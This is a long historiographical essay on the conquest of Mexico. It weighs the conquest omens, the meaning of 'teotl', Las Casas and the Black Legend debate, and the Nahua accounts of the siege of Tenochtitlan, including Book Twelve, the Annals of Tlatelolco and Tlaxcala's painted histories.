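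The omens that supposedly warned of the Spaniards' coming have a similar history. The historian Felipe Fernández-Armesto found that those in Book Twelve closely match portents in Greek and Latin books that Sahagún's students could have read. The Tlaxcalan writer Diego Muñoz Camargo lists the same omens, but they all concern the Mexica capital, and Lockhart thought no genuine Tlaxcalan tradition would have focused on it. Todorov agreed that people made up the omens afterwards, and he took this as evidence of how they thought. Yet he also held that the prophecies had paralysed those who knew them, which was impossible if they were composed after the war.

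Townsend points out that Sahagún's assistants came from the families of nobles and priests, whose job had been to foresee events such as the conquest. Durán recorded a speech in which Moctezuma calls his seers liars and frauds. It was kinder for their descendants to believe that the seers had read the signs correctly and been overwhelmed by the truth. No assistant left a statement saying so, but this explains why Nahua authors repeated a story that flattered Spaniards and made their own grandparents look helpless.

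### What *teteo* could mean

The strongest evidence on the other side is that Nahuas called the Spaniards *teteo*, the plural of *teotl*, which sixteenth-century dictionaries translate simply as "god". Several conquistadors insisted that they had been called this, which Spaniards spelled *teules*, and Sahagún's students believed that their parents had used the word. Motolinía reports that people in the first villages took a horse and rider for one creature, discovered their mistake within days, and went on calling the men *teules* until after the war, when they were ordered to say *cristianos*. He adds scornfully that some Spaniards were sorry to lose the title.

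Townsend thinks the Nahuas had no ready way to identify the Spaniards, because they normally identified a stranger by his altepetl or his office, and the Spaniards had neither in any world the Nahuas knew. In Durán's history, Malinche tells Moctezuma's envoys that "these gods" kiss their hands and will eat. When Cortés and the viceroys later held power, Nahuatl authors who had used *teotl* began calling them tlatoani. In Book Twelve, during the talks after the surrender of Tenochtitlan, an angry priest calls Cortés *teotl* while refusing to hand over gold. Cuauhtemoc calms him and uses a word for "lord", so *teotl* seems to be the less submissive term in that scene.

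Bernal Díaz translated *teule* as "god" or "demon", and one of his stories makes little sense if the word meant only a glorious being. Some coastal allies wanted help against a Mexica garrison, and Cortés, as a joke, sent them an old musketeer named Heredia, who was lame, scarred and blind in one eye. The local rulers announced that they were bringing a *teule* to kill the Mexica. Townsend concludes that they saw the Spaniards as something like dangerous sorcerers whom they might turn against their overlords. Díaz told the story as an example of Cortés's guile, but the allies were also using Heredia for their own ends.

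*Teotl* could also refer to a person who stood in for a god. Molly Bassett's chapter *Meeting the Gods* takes this possibility furthest. She describes teteo as marvellous, valuable beings with their own possessions, calendar dates and occupations, and argues that someone who put on a god's belongings could become its *teixiptla*, or local embodiment. On her reading, Moctezuma gave Cortés divine costumes to place him in a ritual that could end with his sacrifice. This fits an older theory by the Mexican historian Alfredo López Austin that a god's force could enter a human being, leave at death and pass to someone else, as Annabeth Headrick explains in a review of *The Myth of Quetzalcoatl* (2017). Moctezuma could then have treated Cortés as a *teotl* while knowing he was a man. However, Bassett's main sources for the gifts are the Florentine Codex and a painted manuscript of 1571–1590, which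 are good evidence for what teteo were but much weaker evidence for what Moctezuma intended.

Martínez Baracs thinks the sceptics have gone too far. She notes that León-Portilla, the Mexican scholar whose anthology made the indigenous accounts famous, had answered an earlier sceptic, Victor Frankl, in 1974. His evidence included the Annals of Tlatelolco, in which Moctezuma's envoys give Cortés two suns of precious metal, kill people in front of him and offer him blood in an eagle vessel. She takes this as a sign that the envoys thought him divine, and asks why it should be unthinkable that some Nahuas occasionally wondered, at first, whether these men were gods. That is conceivable, but she relies on the doubtful date of 1528 for the Annals, and the passage she quotes does not mention Quetzalcoatl. Even if she is right, a passing suspicion among some people on the coast would not show that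 Moctezuma was paralysed for months.

### Misreading on both sides

Restall replies to such theories that both sides misread each other and both adapted. The Spaniards heard *teotl*, remembered it as "god" and largely forgot its other meanings. According to Restall and Townsend, Cortés either misunderstood or deliberately twisted polite Nahua formulas of welcome. *Old World Princes And New World Potentates*, an article on how the first conquistadors pictured foreign rulers, points out that they sought the highest authority everywhere but sometimes found it hard to tell who really mattered. During the siege Cortés built a catapult that never worked, yet he believed it had terrified the Mexica. Nahuas remembered the stone dropping almost straight down while the Spaniards jabbed their fingers at one another.

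Moctezuma's recorded actions do not look like paralysis either. After the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517, he had the coast watched. When Cortés landed, he sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats. He offered yearly tribute if the Spaniards would turn back, and Townsend believes he tried at least twice to have them killed on the way. She thinks he admitted them for a political reason, because a battle with heavy losses in sight of the capital would have shown his subjects that he could no longer protect them. No record of his deliberations survives, so this is her inference, but it fits his actions at least as well as Todorov's explanation does.

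Todorov also underrated the Mexica as deceivers. Garnizov (2025), in *Tzvetan Todorov and Anthropology*, recalls an objection from the Sri Lankan anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere, who cited Díaz's report that Aztecs told the Spaniards in detail how they would cook and eat them. The Aztecs were using words to frighten an enemy, which Todorov thought Cortés did better. Another anthropologist, Richard Handler, pointed out that the Aztecs had conquered and governed their own neighbours very effectively. He also doubted that styles of interpretation can do much to decide a war.

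The Australian historian Inga Clendinnen, as Townsend summarises her, accepts that the two sides saw the war differently but reaches almost the opposite conclusion about whether the Mexica were in awe of the Spaniards. The Mexica respected the horses and despised the riders. Warriors often killed Spaniards with a blow to the back of the head, as they did criminals, instead of sparing them for sacrifice, and they sacrificed captives mainly where other Spaniards could see it. The Mexica remained skilled at deception after the war. When Cortés ordered nobles to send their sons to the friars' school, they sent servants instead, confident that the Spaniards would not know the difference.

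Part of the theory survives, because the Spaniards had been invading inhabited islands for a generation before 1519 and had developed routines for it. Glantz's *Lengua y conquista* traces one of these routines, seizing local people as interpreters, back to Columbus. Cortés arrived knowing that he needed translators, that he should find the ruler and that the ruler would have enemies. Moctezuma had no comparable experience of Europeans. The Spaniards' advantage was in experience and information, and much of it depended on Malinche telling Cortés what people were saying. Todorov himself remarked that it was the Indians who quickly learned Spanish, and not the other way round.

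Reviving the rest of this view would take earlier evidence. Gruetzmacher (2015) traces Todorov's theory to a 1979 essay comparing Cortés, Díaz and León-Portilla's anthology, and most of the indigenous texts in that anthology date from the 1550s or later. A pre-conquest manuscript prophesying Quetzalcoatl's return would change the argument, as would testimony from the 1520s by someone who had sat in Moctezuma's council and heard him follow omens over military advice. Diamond's claim would similarly need evidence that Pizarro or his advisers based the ambush on something they had read.

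## Las Casas, the Black Legend and its opponents

Gómara, Prescott, Diamond and Todorov all asked why the Spaniards won. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Spanish priest who knew many conquistadors, thought their victory needed little explanation, since in his view well-armed men had attacked peaceful people who had done them no harm. He considered "conquest" a polite word for robbery and murder. His short *Brevísima relación de la destrucción de las Indias*, printed in 1552, became the best-known indictment of the conquest and the main target of the conquest's defenders.

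### What Las Casas saw himself

Las Casas went to the Caribbean in 1502 and for years lived much as other settlers did. According to a note to an English translation of his book, he adopted the views in it only in 1514, the year he gave up his encomienda in Cuba. He later became a Dominican friar and bishop of Chiapas.

Las Casas had seen one of the worst events in his book himself. While he was travelling through Cuba as a chaplain, the people of a large village came out to meet the Spaniards with fish and bread. The soldiers suddenly attacked and killed, by his count, more than three thousand people who were sitting in front of them. But he reached Mexico and Guatemala only in the 1530s, after the main campaigns, and he never reached Peru. For those conquests he relied on documents and on what friars and former soldiers told him. His chapter on Peru rests largely on a statement by Marcos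 de Niza, a Franciscan who had travelled there. The 1552 edition, *Breuissima relacion de la destruycion de las Indias*, also includes part of a letter by a participant in the campaign it describes.

Critics were attacking Las Casas's credibility by 1516, when Pánfilo de Narváez and Antonio Velázquez complained that he "talks about what he doesn't know or hasn't seen" (quoted in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters*, 2025). Narváez was not impartial, since he had commanded the expedition on which the massacre in Cuba took place. The complaint is wrong about Cuba, but it would be a fair criticism of much of what Las Casas later wrote about the mainland.

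### A case for the king

Las Casas wrote the book in 1542, while Charles V's advisers were considering reform. The New Laws of that year abolished the enslavement of indigenous people and stopped the granting of new encomiendas, though colonists resisted and got some of the strictest provisions weakened. Ten years later, when other men were asking for licences to conquer, he had the book printed with a dedication to Prince Philip. He wanted the prince to persuade the king to refuse the licences.

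This purpose explains much of what he left out. Spanish jurists accepted that a ruler could make war on people who had injured him, and that his soldiers could enslave the captives. Las Casas therefore insisted that the Indians had never harmed a Christian until Christians had repeatedly harmed them. If he was right, every conquest was illegal and the conquerors had to return everything they had taken. An unprovoked Indian attack would have weakened his case, and his chapter on Mexico leaves out the battles the Tlaxcalans fought against Cortés before they joined him.

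Las Casas describes the same scenes in province after province. People come out with food, and the Spaniards attack without warning, often carrying out one conspicuous massacre to terrify everyone else, which is how he explains the massacre at Cholula. The Spaniards then burn the local lords to make them give up their gold, and they set dogs on the people who run. Some of this repetition is plausible, because the companies learned from one another and had the same reasons to want gold quickly. But it also makes the chapters seem written to a pattern.

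Las Casas sometimes names the victims, such as Hatuey, a lord whom Spaniards burned alive in Cuba, but he rarely names the killers. Cortés, Alvarado and Pizarro appear as "the captain" or "the tyrant". Readers at court could work out who they were, and leaving out the names put the blame on the whole practice of licensed conquest instead of on a few bad men. It also made many of the stories impossible to check. Edelmayer, in *The "Leyenda Negra" and the Circulation of Anti-Catholic and Anti-Spanish Prejudices*, quotes one in which a Spaniard out hunting feeds a baby to his hungry dogs. Las Casas gives no name or date and says only that it happened in a province of New Spain.

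### The death tolls

Las Casas gives round numbers, mostly in the millions. He writes that Hispaniola had more than three million people when the Spaniards came and that barely two hundred were left in 1542. He was about right on how few survived. The royal chronicler Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo, an opponent of his, thought there were fewer than five hundred in 1548. His figure for the original population is much less certain. Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah estimated about eight million people, and Ángel Rosenblat about a hundred thousand. The demographer Massimo Livi Bacci more recently estimated two or three hundred thousand, roughly a tenth of what Las Casas claimed.

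Las Casas writes in his account of Guatemala that Alvarado, his brothers and their men killed four or five million people between 1524 and 1540. The historians W. George Lovell and Christopher Lutz estimate that Guatemala had about two million people before the conquest. Las Casas's figure is not credible, even allowing for Alvarado's campaigns in neighbouring regions.

Las Casas says the Spaniards killed more than four million people in Mexico in twelve years with swords, lances and fire. Estimates of the population of central Mexico in 1519 range from about 4.5 million to 25 million. If the lowest estimate is right, his figure would mean the Spaniards killed nearly everyone. It is arithmetically possible under the highest estimate, but no other evidence supports killing by hand on such a scale.

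Las Casas estimated that more than twelve million people had died across the Indies, and thought the true number was above fifteen million. That may be too low for the total loss. By Cook and Borah's figures, which are the highest, central Mexico alone lost nearly nineteen million people between 1518 and 1548. But Las Casas was wrong about the cause. He hardly mentions epidemics, which most modern historians think killed far more people than Spanish weapons did.

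### What he shared with the conquistadors

Las Casas hated the conquistadors' boast that a few Spaniards had defeated many Indians, but he accepted most of its facts. In the *Brevísima relación*, a small number of Spaniards destroy whole kingdoms. He writes that the Indians' weapons were so feeble that their wars were little more than children's games, and that the Indians at first believed the Spaniards had come from heaven. He defends their right to fight back, but in his account their resistance almost never changes the outcome. Xerez could have agreed with nearly all of this except the moral judgement.

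Even Las Casas's own evidence does not fit his portrayal of indigenous people as innocent victims. He reports that Alvarado took ten or twenty thousand indigenous men with him on campaign, which would mean that they greatly outnumbered the Spaniards. Las Casas treats them as conquered people whom a tyrant had forced to fight and left so hungry that they ate their captives. Some were certainly forced, but Dyck, reviewing recent work on Guatemala, describes Tlaxcalans and other Nahuas who took part as conquistadors, and the Kaqchikels, a Maya people who allied with Alvarado and later rose against him. Dyck observes that traditional histories gave indigenous people secondary roles, as barbarous enemies or victims of Spanish cruelty. Las Casas did more than anyone to establish them as victims. His argument depended on their innocence, so he had little reason to ask what a Tlaxcalan commander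 wanted from the war.

### How Protestants used the book

Hostility to Spain was older than Las Casas's book. According to Edelmayer, Italians first resented the Aragonese, who had been expanding across the Mediterranean since the late thirteenth century, and later came to resent all Spaniards. The Dutch revolted against Philip II in the 1560s, and in 1576 his unpaid troops, not all of them Spanish, sacked Antwerp and killed about 8,000 people. Dutch pamphleteers could cite Las Casas, a Spanish bishop, as evidence that Spaniards behaved like this everywhere. Dutch and French translations of his book appeared in the late 1570s and an English one in 1583.

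In 1598 the de Bry family, Protestant engravers and publishers in Frankfurt, published a Latin edition of Las Casas's account with copperplate illustrations. The artists had not seen the events and worked from the text. They turned sentences with no date or culprit into detailed scenes with faces, buildings and instruments of torture, which a reader could easily mistake for eyewitness drawings. The title still blamed only "certain Spaniards".

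A less careful London edition appeared in 1689. Its title begins *Popery Truly Display'd in its Bloody Colours* and blames the massacres on the "Popish Spanish Party". It also wrongly calls Las Casas an eyewitness of most of the cruelties. Edelmayer notes that the timing was convenient because England had just prevented a Catholic dynasty and was trying to gain a foothold in the Caribbean. Las Casas had often called the killers simply "the Christians", since part of his complaint was that they disgraced the name. Changing the label turned a Catholic bishop's appeal to a Catholic king into an argument against Catholics.

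### The defenders

Bernardo de Vargas Machuca, a veteran conquistador, wrote a reply to Las Casas in 1618. In a passage that Restall quotes in *Apocalypse Then?*, Vargas Machuca argues that the conquerors wanted to win souls for heaven and vassals for the king, and that cruelly destroying the Indians would have left them with neither. This explains well why the Crown did not want its new subjects dead, but it is a weaker defence of individual soldiers, who had often gone into debt to join an expedition and might not stay long. Las Casas had already described men who wanted "to stuff themselves with riches in a very few days", and such men had little interest in the Crown's future tax revenue.

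Julián Juderías, an official in the Spanish foreign ministry, popularised the term "Black Legend" (*leyenda negra*) in a prize-winning essay that he published as a book in 1914. Spain had recently lost the last of its empire, and its execution of the educator Francisco Ferrer in 1909 had caused protests abroad. Juderías complained that foreigners had portrayed Spaniards since the sixteenth century as ignorant, fanatical and always ready for violent repression. He was writing about Spain's reputation in Europe, but in the 1940s the Argentine historian Rómulo Carbia applied the idea to America and accused Las Casas of exaggerating the brutality to win better treatment for the Indians. Edelmayer finds the term useful for describing anti-Spanish writing, but adds that it also let Spaniards dismiss any criticism without considering it.

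### Is the legend a legend?

In 1949 the American historian Lewis Hanke argued that Las Casas's career was evidence in Spain's favour, because no other colonial power had tried to put its conquests on a moral footing. According to Maltby's *The Black Legend*, Benjamin Keen replied in 1969 that the reforms had done the Indians little good and that the conquest had been as brutal as Las Casas claimed, so the Black Legend was fact. Keen pointed out that other chroniclers supported the accusations, including Gómara, who is a strong witness because he admired Cortés. Keen also warned against a "White Legend" that treated Spain's laws as a description of how people actually lived.

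Hanke answered that colonists would not have fought the New Laws so hard if nobody meant to enforce them. He cited northern Mexico, where from 1585 the Crown gradually replaced a war of fire and sword with gifts of food and clothing, and most of the peoples it had been fighting settled down. He also objected to judging Spain by population figures and living standards, which he considered twentieth-century criteria.

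The example shows that royal policy could have real effects, but it dates from more than sixty years after the fall of Tenochtitlan. It is also reasonable to ask about population when the accusation is mass death, though the figures alone cannot show how many people were killed and how many died of disease. The laws support Keen's argument as well as Hanke's, since many describe the abuses they were meant to stop. In the seventeenth century the jurist Juan de Solórzano had to leave some of these laws out of a book so that foreigners would not read about the mistreatment.

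Much of the disagreement was over what "Black Legend" meant. Charles Gibson, a historian of the Aztecs under Spanish rule, argued that the term is useful only as a name for the belief that Spaniards were uniquely evil. Keen refused to compare Spain with other empires, so he could not show that this belief was true. Maltby calls Spanish behaviour in the conquest appalling but not unique. By Gibson's definition, the legend is false even if most of the atrocities happened.

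### Cervantes and the conquistadors' religion

Fernando Cervantes, a Mexican-born historian at the University of Bristol, has made the most prominent recent attempt to understand the conquistadors on their own terms. His *Conquistadores* (2021) covers 1492 to 1542 and places them in the religious culture of late medieval Europe. He thinks modern revulsion at them often comes from shame about European colonialism and does not help us understand them. He calls their cruelty "unspeakable" at one point but rejects the picture of them as genocidal colonists. He also points out that the conquistadors were not to blame for the great harm that nineteenth-century liberal reforms did to indigenous communities.

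Restall thinks Cervantes's book has much of the spirit of Vargas Machuca's defence. Dyck is more generous. He praises its corrections to popular ideas about Spanish law and conversion, but objects that it says too little about slavery, although the capture of slaves drove many early expeditions, and that it ignores the widespread sexual exploitation of indigenous women. Dyck adds that Cervantes describes the friars' campaigns against native religion without explaining that forced labour built their monasteries, and that he does not try to describe the indigenous societies in detail.

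These gaps matter because Cervantes concludes that the conquistadors transformed Europe's idea of the world "more or less through their own agency". Dyck asks about the allies, guides, interpreters, porters and enslaved Africans who made that possible. Cervantes is talking here about European ideas, not about who won the battles, and he acknowledges indigenous allies elsewhere. Still, Dyck's question is fair, since the Spaniards could not have gone far enough to change anyone's ideas without the people Dyck lists. Religion doesn't explain how the Spaniards won, though it can help explain how men who tortured prisoners for gold thought of themselves as good Christians.

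### The request for an apology

In 2019 Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, asked King Felipe VI to apologise for the abuses of the conquest, and the Spanish government refused. His successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, received the king in Mexico City in June 2026. Pichel Montes (2026), in *La reunión de Felipe VI con Sheinbaum y otros momentos clave*, described the meeting as the end of the diplomatic tensions that had begun under López Obrador.

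On 26 June, Sheinbaum said that the request still stood, although the meeting had been cordial, as Rodriguez reported in *Sheinbaum mantiene petición de perdón a España* (2026). Three days later, according to Diario de Yucatán's *Claudia Sheinbaum reconoce al rey de España por hablar de abusos* (2026), she gave Felipe credit for speaking about abuses during the conquest. She did not attend the Ibero-American summit in Madrid in early November, but her foreign minister went and emphasised the countries' good relations. By late November, she was calling the relationship extraordinary, according to Confirmado's *Sheinbaum destaca la «extraordinaria relación» de México y España* (2026).

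The two governments have therefore repaired their relations without resolving Mexico's request for an apology. Sheinbaum presents the request as a matter of historical recognition for the country's indigenous peoples.

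## Nahua accounts of the fall of Tenochtitlan

Las Casas, writing in Spanish for a Spanish king, portrayed indigenous people as victims. Nahuas who had lived through the siege of Tenochtitlan described the Mexica as losing but fighting hard, and they remembered individual warriors by name. By the 1550s, younger men were writing these accounts down in Nahuatl.

The longest account is Book Twelve of the Florentine Codex, the last part of Sahagún's encyclopedia of Nahua life. Most of the others are annals, the year-by-year histories that Nahuas kept for their own altepetl. Huber and Schwaller warn that Nahuas wrote all of these texts under Spanish rule, so historians have to consider what was safe to write.

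### How Sahagún's team made Book Twelve

Sahagún began his encyclopedia with a Spanish draft of all the subjects he meant to cover, and he worked from questionnaires, as López Austin explains in *The Research Method of Fray Bernardino de Sahagún*. Set questions were probably less suited to the story of a war than to a list of gods or trades. Terraciano (2014), in *Narrativas de Tlatelolco sobre la Conquista de Mexico*, dates the 41 short chapters of Book Twelve to about 1555, when Sahagún was living in Tlatelolco. He recalled that the town's indigenous governor and council had assigned him eight or ten leading men who knew the old customs well. A few students from the Franciscan college there worked with them.

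The team finished the surviving manuscript in 1577, after about thirty years' work on the encyclopedia. *Competing Narratives on the Conquest of Mexico* (Richter, Houtrouw and Fitzgerald 2020) names seven of the Nahua authors and artists, including Antonio Valeriano, Alonso Vegerano and Martín Jacobita. Each page has their Nahuatl text in one column and a Spanish version in the other.

Sahagún also changed the material he collected, and Townsend traces one such change through the drafts of an earlier book of the codex. In the 1550s, Sahagún's assistants wrote down stories of Quetzalcoatl as a god. Sahagún added notes in Spanish in the margin, describing him instead as a mortal hero, "another Hercules". In the next draft, the assistants translated the notes into Nahuatl and copied them into the text, leaving out the reference to Hercules. A reader who had only the finished Nahuatl text would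 mistake Sahagún's idea for a Nahua tradition.

### Two texts and a set of pictures

The Spanish column of Book Twelve is much shorter than the Nahuatl. Scholars have usually assumed that Sahagún translated it alone, but Ríos Castaño, in *From the 'Memoriales con escolios' to the Florentine Codex*, argues that Sahagún's Nahua assistants co-authored the Spanish. If so, the differences between the columns may reflect what Nahuas thought fit for Spanish readers, and not only the friar's cuts.

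One of the sharpest differences between the Nahuatl and Spanish columns comes in the twelfth chapter, where Moctezuma sends a nobleman, Tzihuacpopocatzin, to meet Cortés between the two volcanoes with banners of gold and precious feathers. Lockhart translated each column separately in *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 12*. In the Nahuatl, the Spaniards smile and rejoice, and "like monkeys they grabbed the gold". They are starved for it, "piggishly wanting it", and wave the banners and babble to one another. In the Spanish, they merely "greatly rejoiced over the gold, for they held it in great esteem".

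The Nahuatl column is fuller, but it is not always the more literal record. When Tzihuacpopocatzin pretends to be Moctezuma, its Spaniards tell him in a dozen ways that he cannot fool them, dazzle them or throw mud in their eyes. Formal Nahuatl speech piles up near-synonyms like this, but Spanish soldiers did not talk that way. The passage is excellent evidence of what Nahuas thought of Spaniards by the 1550s, but much weaker evidence of what anyone said on the mountain pass in 1519.

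Even the headings differ, with the Nahuatl describing how "war was waged here in the altepetl of Mexico" and the Spanish referring to "the conquest of New Spain". The Nahuatl wording fits a wider pattern. In a chapter of Huber and Schwaller's volume, Stephanie Wood examines Nahuatl texts from early and late in the colonial period and finds little sign that Nahuas thought of themselves as a conquered people.

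The painters filled the space left by the short Spanish text with battles, brave Mexica warriors and atrocities by the Spaniards and their allies. Richter and colleagues note that on some pages pictures replace the Spanish text altogether. One picture shows Spaniards throwing the bodies of Moctezuma and Itzcuauhtzin, the ruler of Tlatelolco, into the water. Richter and colleagues also find signs that the authors were cautious about the killing of Moctezuma. A painter could show Spaniards disposing of his body without anyone having to write down who had killed him.

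### From omens to a record of war

Book Twelve opens with eight omens, which Lockhart translates in *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 01*. A tongue of fire stands in the night sky for a year. The temple of Huitzilopochtli, the Mexica's patron god, burns, and water only feeds the flames. Lightning strikes another temple in a drizzle, without thunder. A comet falls in daylight. The lake boils up without wind and floods houses. A woman cries at night that her children must leave. Hunters catch a bird with a mirror in its head, in which Moctezuma sees armed men riding on deer. People with two heads appear and vanish once Moctezuma has looked at them.

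Parts of this chapter seem to have been written after the Spaniards arrived. The Nahuatl text calls the burning temple the house of the *diablo* Huitzilopochtli, using the Spanish word for the devil. The fire in the sky supposedly appeared ten years before the Spaniards came, in the year Twelve House, but if Cortés landed in One Reed (1519), the most recent Twelve House was only two years earlier, in 1517, the year the first Spanish ship reached the coast. Townsend adds in *Burying the White Gods* that these omens do not appear in other Nahuatl sources, which would be strange if the whole city had seen them.

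Lockhart noticed that Book Twelve reads almost like two separate works. The opening part, from the first sight of Spanish sails to Alvarado's attack on the dancers at the festival of Toxcatl, resembles a fable, full of portents and Moctezuma's private terrors. The second part, from the uprising after that attack to the surrender, reads like a military archivist's record.

Townsend attributes the difference to what the informants, old men by the 1550s, could have known. They had been young in 1520, and many had probably fought or at least followed the fighting closely. None of them would have sat in Moctezuma's council, because his advisers were older men and those closest to him had died in the war. The informants could therefore describe a canal fight from memory, but they had only rumour and hindsight for a conversation in the palace.

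This is the best guide to using Book Twelve, though some of what comes before Toxcatl is still useful. Thousands of people watched the Spaniards march into the city, and the pages on their clattering armour and their dogs may well preserve what the crowd saw. Townsend also finds it revealing that the Spaniards in these chapters keep asking for Moctezuma, as they do when they meet Tzihuacpopocatzin. The scenes may be invented, but they seem to reflect real unease that the Spaniards knew which ruler to look for, when no Mexica could have set out to find Charles V.

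Lockhart had another reason to distrust the awestruck opening. From the 1550s, lawsuits and church records survive as well as histories, and they show Nahuas pursuing the interests of their own towns and fitting the newcomers into familiar categories. He thought it very unlikely that the same people had spent the previous twenty-five years in "wide-mouthed amazement".

### Tlatelolco against Tenochtitlan

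Tlatelolco lost a war to its twin city, Tenochtitlan, in 1473, and its people still resented the defeat when Sahagún came to live among them. Many of the Nahua writers of Book Twelve came from Tlatelolco, according to Terraciano, and so did many of the book's heroes. The Tlatelolcan lord Temilotzin helps drive back an attack by Spaniards and their Xochimilca allies, fights in eagle costume with a captured Spanish sword, and at the end sends Cuauhtemoc off by canoe to surrender. A picture reproduced in Fine Books Magazine (2023) shows another Tlatelolcan, Tzilacatzin, hurling stones at the invaders.

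In this account, Itzcuauhtzin, the ruler of Tlatelolco, receives a grand and tearful funeral, while Moctezuma's body stinks as it burns and bystanders curse him.

The scholars and scribes whom Sahagún named came from Tlatelolco, Azcapotzalco, Cuauhtitlan and Xochimilco. This complicates Townsend's idea that his assistants, whom she takes for sons and grandsons of the elite of Tenochtitlan, invented the omens to protect their own forebears. The named men's families also had priests and seers to defend, but they had no need to defend Moctezuma, and a story that showed him trembling would have suited Tlatelolco.

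Contempt for Moctezuma also appears in a source from Tenochtitlan itself. The Codex Aubin, a set of annals written and painted in the 1560s and 1570s, tells a story similar to the one from Tlatelolco. After Moctezuma's death, a man named Apanecatl carries the body on his back from one district to another. People chase him away from the first and shoot arrows at him in the next. Writers from two rival cities remembered that Moctezuma died despised, which is far better evidence than either text alone, although both date from a generation or more after his death.

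### The Annals of Tlatelolco

Tlatelolco's own annals are older than the finished Florentine Codex, and no friar seems to have directed their writing. The traditional date of 1528 is doubtful, and Terraciano follows Lockhart in dating the older manuscript to about 1545. Prem and Dyckerhoff find at least three different handwritings in the collection, and its documents disagree on the dates of some early rulers. The history that includes the conquest uses "we" and "here in Tlatelolco". Someone later noted in the margin that the writer had seen the war himself, but Prem and Dyckerhoff treat this note as only a reader's impression.

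One story in the collection appears only in the younger copy, from the seventeenth century. In it, Cuauhtemoc is a ruler of Tlatelolco who travels with Cortés towards Honduras, and the lords of Acallan hold a feast for him on the way. Tenochtitlan's only remaining ruler, a dwarf, is not invited. When Malinche passes his hut, he tells her that Cuauhtemoc is plotting to kill the Spaniards. Cortés has Cuauhtemoc and two other rulers hanged from a ceiba tree without questioning them. Two Tlatelolcan warriors then stow away on Cortés's ship. When Malinche asks how many Spaniards they have killed, one of them, Ecatzin, answers that he doesn't usually count while he runs.

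Some of this matches Spanish sources. Cortés also reported that a Mexica informer, with a name much like the dwarf's, had warned him of a plot, but he did not describe the man as unusually small. The story's age is much less certain. Prem and Dyckerhoff think it came from someone who had heard Ecatzin talk about his adventures, which would put it within living memory of the war. Julia Madajczak, in a chapter of Huber and Schwaller's book, examines the version attributed to don Diego García de Mendoza Moctezuma, who probably wrote in the late seventeenth century. If the story dates from then, it is evidence of how long people in Tlatelolco held a grudge, but weak evidence of how Cuauhtemoc died.

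The same copy also shows how people could add to a war record over time. Its passage presenting Ecatzin as a hero of the siege is a later addition, missing from the older manuscript.

Other annalists were more candid about what they did not know. In the mid-1500s a young man working on the Annals of Tecamachalco, a town east of the valley of Mexico, could not decipher the painted signs for one of the years. Townsend relates that he gave up and wrote that "in that year a great many things happened".

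### What the besieged remembered

Spanish writers described the siege from the causeways and boats, while the Nahua accounts describe it from inside the city and begin with disease. Book Twelve has a chapter on the smallpox, which raged for sixty days. The sick could not turn over in bed, and many starved because nobody was well enough to feed them. Cortés noticed the later famine, but the people of the city remembered eating lizards, swallows, maize straw and leather, and drinking brackish water. The victorious captains had reason not to report what happened after the surrender, when soldiers searched the refugees for gold and carried off women, some of whom had smeared mud on their faces and dressed in rags to avoid notice.

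The Nahuas also described being shot at. A crossbow bolt "went whining, hissing and humming" and passed right through a man, and gunfire killed people without warning. The Annals of Tlatelolco likewise reports that guns and iron bolts were killing the war leaders. The Codex Aubin records small practical matters as well. When the city stops feeding the Spaniards, Moctezuma sends word that their horses have eaten nothing for two days.

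Such detail does not guarantee accuracy, as Ecatzin's late promotion shows, but some of it can be checked. Cortés's useless catapult appears both in his own letter and in Book Twelve, and Sahagún's elders probably did not rely on the letter for their account.

### *The Broken Spears* and the return to Nahuatl

Most modern readers met these texts in Miguel León-Portilla's anthology *Visión de los vencidos* (1959), which appeared in English in 1962 as *The Broken Spears*. He took most of it from the Florentine Codex, with passages from the Annals of Tlatelolco and two Spanish-language works, the Codex Ramírez and one by Ixtlilxochitl. The anthology was a revelation to readers who had known only the Spanish side, and Townsend calls its importance immeasurable.

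León-Portilla arranged the extracts as one continuous story, starting with the omens. This gave the account of Moctezuma's terrors, from the least reliable part of Book Twelve, the same standing as the accounts of the street fighting. It also presented texts from rival cities as a single account by the defeated, although Ixtlilxochitl was proud of a Texcocan ancestor who had fought beside Cortés. The German publishers went further and titled their translation *Return of the Gods*.

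The English title of León-Portilla's book, *The Broken Spears*, comes from a misreading of a line in the Annals of Tlatelolco. The word there is *omitl*, "bone", but León-Portilla's teacher, Ángel María Garibay, overlooked the first letter and read *mitl*, "arrow" or "dart". León-Portilla kept the dart because it suited the elegy he had in mind, and the English translator, who consulted no Nahuatl expert, made it a spear. The historian John Schwaller showed in 2009 that the original line describes shattered bones. It recalls what crossbows and cannon had done to people.

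In *We People Here* (1993), Lockhart printed the Nahuatl of Book Twelve beside the Spanish and translated each into English, so that readers could see where the Spanish left out the monkeys. The title is a phrase Nahuas used for themselves when they had no word for "Indian". Lockhart advised students to read slowly, transcribing every letter of a text and translating every word, then to wait several months and do it again. He told the young Townsend that people who assumed too quickly would "accidentally make things up".

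Townsend based *Fifth Sun* (2019), a history of the Aztecs from before the empire until well into Spanish rule, largely on the annals. The historian J. H. Elliott admired its verve but thought she could have been more generous to pioneers such as León-Portilla. She credits León-Portilla in her introduction to *After the Broken Spears* (2025), where she also says that historians should compare texts Nahuas produced with friars to others of that kind, and test them against what Nahuas wrote for one another. This test weakens the case for the omens in Book Twelve, which no independent annal records. It supports the book's account of guns and iron bolts, which the annalist of Tlatelolco had described about ten years before Sahagún's team began Book Twelve.

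## The allies who said they had conquered Mexico

In her introduction to Matthew and Oudijk's *Indian Conquistadors* (2007), a collection of studies of the people who fought beside the Spaniards, Susan Schroeder notes that nobody has yet found the Spanish word *conquista* in Nahuatl annals, though *conquistador* appears fairly often in indigenous histories. She adds that several peoples of central Mexico soon took the word for themselves. They had helped to destroy Tenochtitlan or had marched with Spanish captains to Guatemala, Oaxaca and the north. Their towns recorded these campaigns in paintings, histories and petitions, and usually gave their own warriors the most credit.

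### Tlaxcala's version

In June 1552 the town council of Tlaxcala ordered a painting of Cortés's arrival and the war that followed, for a delegation to take to Charles V. The most famous picture of this kind is the Lienzo de Tlaxcala, a painted cloth from about 1550. An eighteenth-century Tlaxcalan official wrote that there had been three originals, one each for the king, the viceroy and the town. All three are lost. The town's original disappeared after it went to Mexico City for copying. Historians now rely on copies that differ in places.

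Florine Asselbergs compares the copies in a chapter of Matthew and Oudijk's book. The lords of Tlaxcala's four districts appear at the top with Spanish officials, around the town's emblem. Below them are at least 87 square scenes. These begin with friendly meetings between Cortés and the Tlaxcalan lords, then cover the war against the Mexica and a long series of later conquests, which in one version reach as far as Nicaragua.

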